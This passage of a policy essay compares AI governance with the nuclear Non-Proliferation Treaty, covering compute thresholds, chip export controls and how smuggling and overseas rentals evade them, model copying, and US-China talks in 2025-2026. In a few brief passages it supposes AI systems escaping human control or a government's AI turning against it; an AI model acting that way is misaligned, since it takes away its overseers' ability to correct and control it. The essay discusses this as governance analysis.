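| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, matched Grok 4 less than seven months later with about one eighty-sixth of the computation. If efficiency had improved threefold each year, the computation needed would have fallen by less than half over that period. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and the scores have margins of error of several points. A firmer comparison is the updated DeepSeek-R1, which matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet after three months with about an eighth of the computation.

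Such pairs exaggerate the general rate of progress because they compare an expensive model with a cheap one. The cheap model's developer may also have trained it on the outputs of a richer developer's model. But a regulator has to worry about the cheapest way to reach a dangerous ability, whatever made it cheap. By these estimates, Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5 or Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher.

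All six models exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft. But if training became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match Kimi K2.5 within that limit about 19 months after its release.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a panel of experts that would regularly revise the compute threshold. The panel would lower it when a model reached a given level of performance with less computation than earlier models had needed. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission adjust its threshold without a full parliamentary vote. A flexible limit is better than a fixed one, but the panel would react only after someone had built the more efficient model. Each reduction would also bring more computers under the rules. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run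 on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Chips as the scarce ingredient

Supporters of an AI treaty reply that AI also depends on a scarce physical ingredient, advanced chips. Nobody can copy a chip over the internet, and, as Belfield stresses, very few companies can make advanced ones. When a chip is stolen, it is missing from its owner's stock, as stolen plutonium would be. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes it fairly visible to other governments, although they warn that this could change.

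Running a copied model also takes chips, but far fewer. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen can hold a terabyte of weights, and sixteen leave some memory for running the model. Scher and colleagues' draft would let an owner keep sixteen undeclared, so someone who obtained a trillion-parameter model could run one copy without telling anyone. Serving millions of people, or running many thousands of AI agents at once, would still require large data centres.

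| | Plutonium | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make more | states with reactors and reprocessing plants | a few companies and their suppliers | anyone with a copy |
| What the owner loses in a theft | the material | the chips | nothing from the stock |
| Amount needed | changes little for a given bomb | falls as training methods improve | one copy |
| How long it stays useful | thousands of years | several years, until newer chips overtake it | indefinitely, though newer models overtake it |
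| Ordinary uses | reactor fuel | most AI work | any task the model can do |

Cutting off a state's supply of chips hurts it more as time passes, because chips age. A state with a hidden store of chips falls further behind each time its rivals buy new ones, whereas it could leave hidden plutonium alone for decades.

American controls have already had some effect. Chinese companies that could not import the best Nvidia chips rented them in other countries, and those chips were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to reporting cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 now restricts such rentals. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the interval between the company's major models from six months to a year or more. That would delay the models substantially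 but not prevent Moonshot from building them.

### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Smuggling is the most obvious way around chip controls. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he now believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News. A chip worth tens of thousands of dollars is small and gives off no radiation that a border detector could pick up. A registry like the one Belfield proposes could show that a chip was missing, but someone would still have to find it.

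Renting chips is easier than smuggling them, and for years much of it was legal. A photo caption in The Business Times cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The United States has closed such gaps in its chip export controls one at a time. In May 2026 it confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need the same licences as their parents, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

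Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship American chips to a data centre outside the United States if the centre gives customers from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100s, KIberblick explains. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for H100s, 750 of them could do the computation that went into Kimi K2.5 in about three months, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than four years. The limit therefore hinders work at the frontier but still allows customers to train a model as good as the open-weight leaders of early 2026. Moonshot is also trying to rent more capacity in Europe.

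Governments change their minds about which chips to sell, and one that regrets a sale can refuse to supply more but has no easy way to recover chips already abroad. In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on the Nvidia H200 and similar chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, replaced a presumption that it would refuse sales to China with case-by-case review. Sellers had to meet conditions that included testing in the United States and checks on customers and remote users, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

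Buyers can also look for other suppliers. Constantin reports that Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips, and that Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Chip controls, like the safeguards that depended on India's need for American heavy water, work only until the buyer has a substitute. Using the controls also gives the buyer a stronger reason to develop one.

### Telling permitted from forbidden use

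Undeclared highly enriched uranium is evidence of a violation, but ten thousand AI chips show an inspector only that a data centre exists. Its operators can use the same chips to train a forbidden model one month and run a customer service the next, and the training leaves no physical trace on the chips.

Belfield describes a possible check in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with a training run that its owner has not reported. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects trade secrets. The auditor would therefore need other records to check the owner's explanation of what the chip was doing.

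Manufacturers could instead build limits into the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss chips that stop after a set amount of computation, need a renewable licence to keep running, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. The last limit would make a large training run difficult but still allow ordinary work on small groups of chips. Some of these mechanisms are not ready for use, and chips already sold would not have them.

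Distillation presents the same difficulty, since developers routinely and legally distil their own models to make cheaper versions. AsiaOne reported that when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard method. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment. A treaty banning distillation across borders would need rules on how many questions a foreign customer may ask and what the customer may do with the answers.

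### What copying does to a treaty

A state that received nuclear weapons in breach of the NPT could still send them back, much as Ukraine sent its Soviet warheads to Russia. A government that had received an AI model could delete it in front of witnesses, but nobody could confirm that it hadn't kept another copy or already passed one on.

A rule on AI transfers would therefore have to apply before a model's first release. Developers might have to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights, and delay publication if the tests found any. Even a short delay would be useful. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to repair their systems before attackers have the same tools. A treaty could try to lengthen that lag, which is a more modest and probably more realistic aim than permanent denial.

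Copying also weakens the rewards and penalties that founders can use to persuade countries to join. In Verdier's model, a country that gains 6 from having the technology, spends 3 to develop it and suffers a penalty of 2 for staying out will join for a reward of 1. If cheaper training halves the development cost and published models halve the penalty, the country will want a reward of 3.5. The founders will also find it harder to provide that reward, because access to their models is worth less when a free one is only months behind.

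The founders could still withhold some things, such as their newest models, new chips and the computing power to run AI on a large scale. These matter to a country that wants to compete at the frontier, but much less to one that would be satisfied with last year's models. If those models are already dangerous, the founders cannot solve the problem the second country poses by controlling supply.

The NPT's negotiators had more time than AI negotiators would have. Only France, China and Israel joined the nuclear powers in the ten years between Ireland's first draft resolution and the treaty's opening for signature. If AI negotiations took as long and open-weight models stayed less than a year behind the leading companies' models, then models as capable as the best ones at the start of the talks would have been free to download for at least nine years before anyone signed.

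## Who could found an AI regime now, 2025 to 2026

By 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union were well placed to found a nonproliferation regime. Both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, each government controlled the technology at home, many other countries depended on one of them, and they had something to offer countries that agreed not to build the weapons. The United States and China are the obvious candidates to found an AI regime, because most of the leading developers work in one or the other. In late 2026 they are less well placed than the two nuclear powers were on all four counts.

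### A shared interest in stopping the spread

When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials met in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, the two presidents agreed in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating.

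In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the purpose of the talks: he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

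Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026) is vaguer. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the NPT in August 1967. Washington and Beijing have not published a common text on military AI, so for now the agreement is only Bessent's summary of a conversation.

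Sharing test methods may also be difficult. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing AI test methods carries a similar risk. If American testers showed Chinese colleagues how they measure a model's hacking skills, they might also reveal which weaknesses they know how to exploit.

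These talks concern accidents, misunderstandings and machines acting without human orders. They do not limit who may have advanced AI. The closest step toward such a limit came in September, when Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*.

In the 1960s both superpowers feared what third countries might do with the bomb, and the Soviet Union feared West Germany above all. In 2026 the American government worries mainly about China itself. Bessent called the American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use against computer networks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China is courting other countries with open-source AI. A ban on releasing model weights would reduce the influence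 China gains this way. China's view might change if someone used a freely available model in a serious attack on it, but for now the two governments share an interest in avoiding accidents much more than in stopping the spread of AI.

### Command over the technology at home

The American government owned every nuclear warhead it promised not to transfer. Companies own most frontier AI models, so a president who made a similar promise about AI would need laws or licences to make the companies keep it.

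Trump has said he does not want such rules. Speaking to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on the day he met Xi, he called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. He then said, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He announced no new order or bill in the reported excerpts. But all three detailed treaty designs require the United States to restrain its own companies, and the speech makes that less likely while Trump is in office.

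Xi, by contrast, publicly called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But China's government, which has more direct power over its companies, has let them publish the weights of their leading models. Xi's support for rules in general is therefore weak evidence that he would accept a rule against transfers.

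American officials refuse to regulate how American companies train AI, but they closely regulate who may buy or rent AI chips. The Commerce Department announced new limits on chip rentals on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi. Nuclear exporters similarly controlled sales of equipment while their own governments went on building weapons.

Some common ground on safety survived the 2025 policy change. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* reports that the Trump administration cut back American work on AI governance but kept a narrower programme on cybersecurity and alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Officials accept that failures in these areas could cause catastrophic harm. The administration has also accepted more commerce between American and Chinese AI companies.

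Private ownership could help negotiators as well as hinder them. A policy paper from Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public. Negotiators could refer to them more easily than to a secret weapons programme.

### Leverage over followers

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each put pressure on different countries. West Germany relied on American protection, and several countries needed American fuel or heavy water for their reactors. When the superpowers acted together, a country that defied one could not easily turn to the other.

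Advanced chips give the United States strong leverage in AI, but it uses much of that leverage against China, the country it would need as a partner. Bessent said the Nvidia H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He also said Chinese orders had been few because China was developing its own chips, which he guessed were "many years behind". Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) agree that controls push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, though they are more optimistic about the result. Each side has a reason to favour its own estimate. The United States can bargain with chips for years if Bessent is right, but it would do better to bargain soon if he is wrong.

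China can apply pressure too. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that four large American chipmakers, Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell, earned more revenue in China than in the United States, and that China has imposed its own export controls. The essay cites this mutual dependence as one reason a decade of American economic pressure on China did not work. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the chip dispute was still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the latest chip restrictions could strain the improved relations between the two governments.

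Other countries can meanwhile switch between the United States and China for AI. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai. This competition for partners looks more like the American and Soviet rivalry over reactor exports in the 1950s than the two superpowers' cooperation in 1967. The United States and China may both come to worry, as the superpowers did, about how independent their customers are becoming. But a country with a research reactor still needed fuel from its supplier, whereas a country that has downloaded a model needs nothing more from the developer to run it.

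### Something worth offering

The NPT's founders offered peaceful nuclear technology and a vague promise of disarmament. China's offer on AI is already substantial, because its companies give away models that are only a few months behind the best. Its official aid is smaller. At Shenzhen, Xi promised $20 million for regional cooperation and new institutions working on subjects from digital technology to clean energy. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 640 Nvidia H100 chips.

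The United States could offer newer chips and access to stronger models, which American companies already sell. To make them a reward for joining, Washington would have to give members better terms than other customers, and companies would lose some sales. The United States could also offer to restrain itself. Article VI of the NPT promised little more than negotiations on disarmament, but countries without the bomb would have found the treaty harder to accept without it. After Trump's speech, the United States is not offering even a duty to negotiate.

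The most generous proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include former OpenAI staff. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The United States and China each keep the means to destroy the other's computing power if the deal breaks down.

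The founders of the NPT withheld weapons technology from most countries and went on developing it themselves. Under the AI Futures plan, the founders of an AI regime would share the technology and slow everyone down, including themselves. Other countries would have much more reason to join, and there would be less secret technology to steal. But the American government would have to give up the lead that Bessent regards as its best defence. Any country that could follow the published research would also be better prepared to race if the deal collapsed.

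### The Paris Call

The two leading powers are reluctant to make rules together, so others have tried to start. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

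The list was still changing the next day. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but lists nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch version also includes verification among the urgent priorities, a word the Canadian version leaves out.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent still took part in the discussions. The governments most able to compel OpenAI and Anthropic, or their Chinese competitors, therefore made no commitment.

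The signers promised to develop a common framework for testing frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a condition that leaves a company plenty of room to refuse. They acknowledged that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models but wanted to preserve the benefits of open development.

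The declaration contains no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. It is weaker than Article VI, which at least legally binds governments. It is useful mostly for its shared testing methods, since future negotiators would need an agreed way to tell whether a model was dangerous.

### Whether to act early or wait

Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. An essay in Fortune (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but either can catch a rabbit alone. An essay from China-US Focus instead describes a prisoner's dilemma and blames the American turn towards deregulation. The table uses invented scores to show how the two games differ for one country.

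| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 5 in a prisoner's dilemma, 3 in a stag hunt | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the country scores more by racing whatever its rival does. In the stag hunt, winning a race alone is worth less than shared restraint, perhaps because the winner could lose control of what it has built. The country then does better to hold back if its rival does. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint pays when

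4p > 3p + (1 − p)

which means that p must be more than one half. If falling behind is a disaster, with a score of −4 instead of 0, then p must be more than five sixths. Two governments can both prefer restraint and still race because neither trusts the other enough, so Martin and Kelly's conclusion depends on verification as well as on the danger.

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026), David Manheim proposes to make cheating less tempting through a public norm that a future superintelligence should punish anyone who broke an agreement in order to build it. Fear that its own AI would turn against it could deter a cautious government, but the governments most likely to cheat would expect their AI to obey them.

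Boudreaux and colleagues disagree about the timing, arguing that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. In Hatz's summary, they also warn that a rival will not see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. On this view, an agreement proposed while the United States is ahead would probably fail, as the Baruch Plan did.

Whether the two countries must wait depends on what they fear. If China mainly fears American domination, it has good reason to catch up before it accepts a limit. If both governments mainly fear losing control of AI, they are both vulnerable already, because a disaster in either country could harm the other. Bessent and Xi have each expressed some of both fears. Their talk of human control suggests that the fear of losing control is growing, but their chip policies and spending still fit the fear of American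 domination.

An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a contest for powerful military technology becomes, because both countries could obtain the technology at about the same time and preserve the balance between them. But Hatz also cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, because each has a reason to cut corners on safety when the lead is narrow. Waiting until countries are evenly matched could therefore make a fair agreement easier to write, but also make a disaster more likely before it is signed.

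Acting early also has risks. The NPT's drafters gave a whole article to peaceful nuclear explosions, which soon stopped mattering, and AI negotiators could make the same mistake about today's models. Perry World House acknowledges that governments want to keep their options open when a technology is new, but argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years. This is a fair point about military use, but much less reassuring about model releases, since a company can release a new model to the public in a day.

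The opportunity for a larger agreement may also be short. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that proposals that would normally have seemed extreme received serious attention between 1944 and 1951, because the atomic bomb had shocked governments. An AI disaster could have a similar effect, and negotiators would then have little time to work out definitions and tests. Unofficial talks can prepare these in advance. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University that began in 2019 and has run for twelve rounds. The dialogue has continued through changes of US president, whereas official climate cooperation shrank when Trump withdrew support in his first term.

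The better course is to act early where agreement about the danger is not needed, and to draft the harder rules before anyone is ready to sign them. Ireland drafted such rules for the NPT in its resolutions, years before the superpowers would accept a treaty. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could settle which incidents each government must report and who will answer when the other calls, even if they still disagree about how dangerous AI is.
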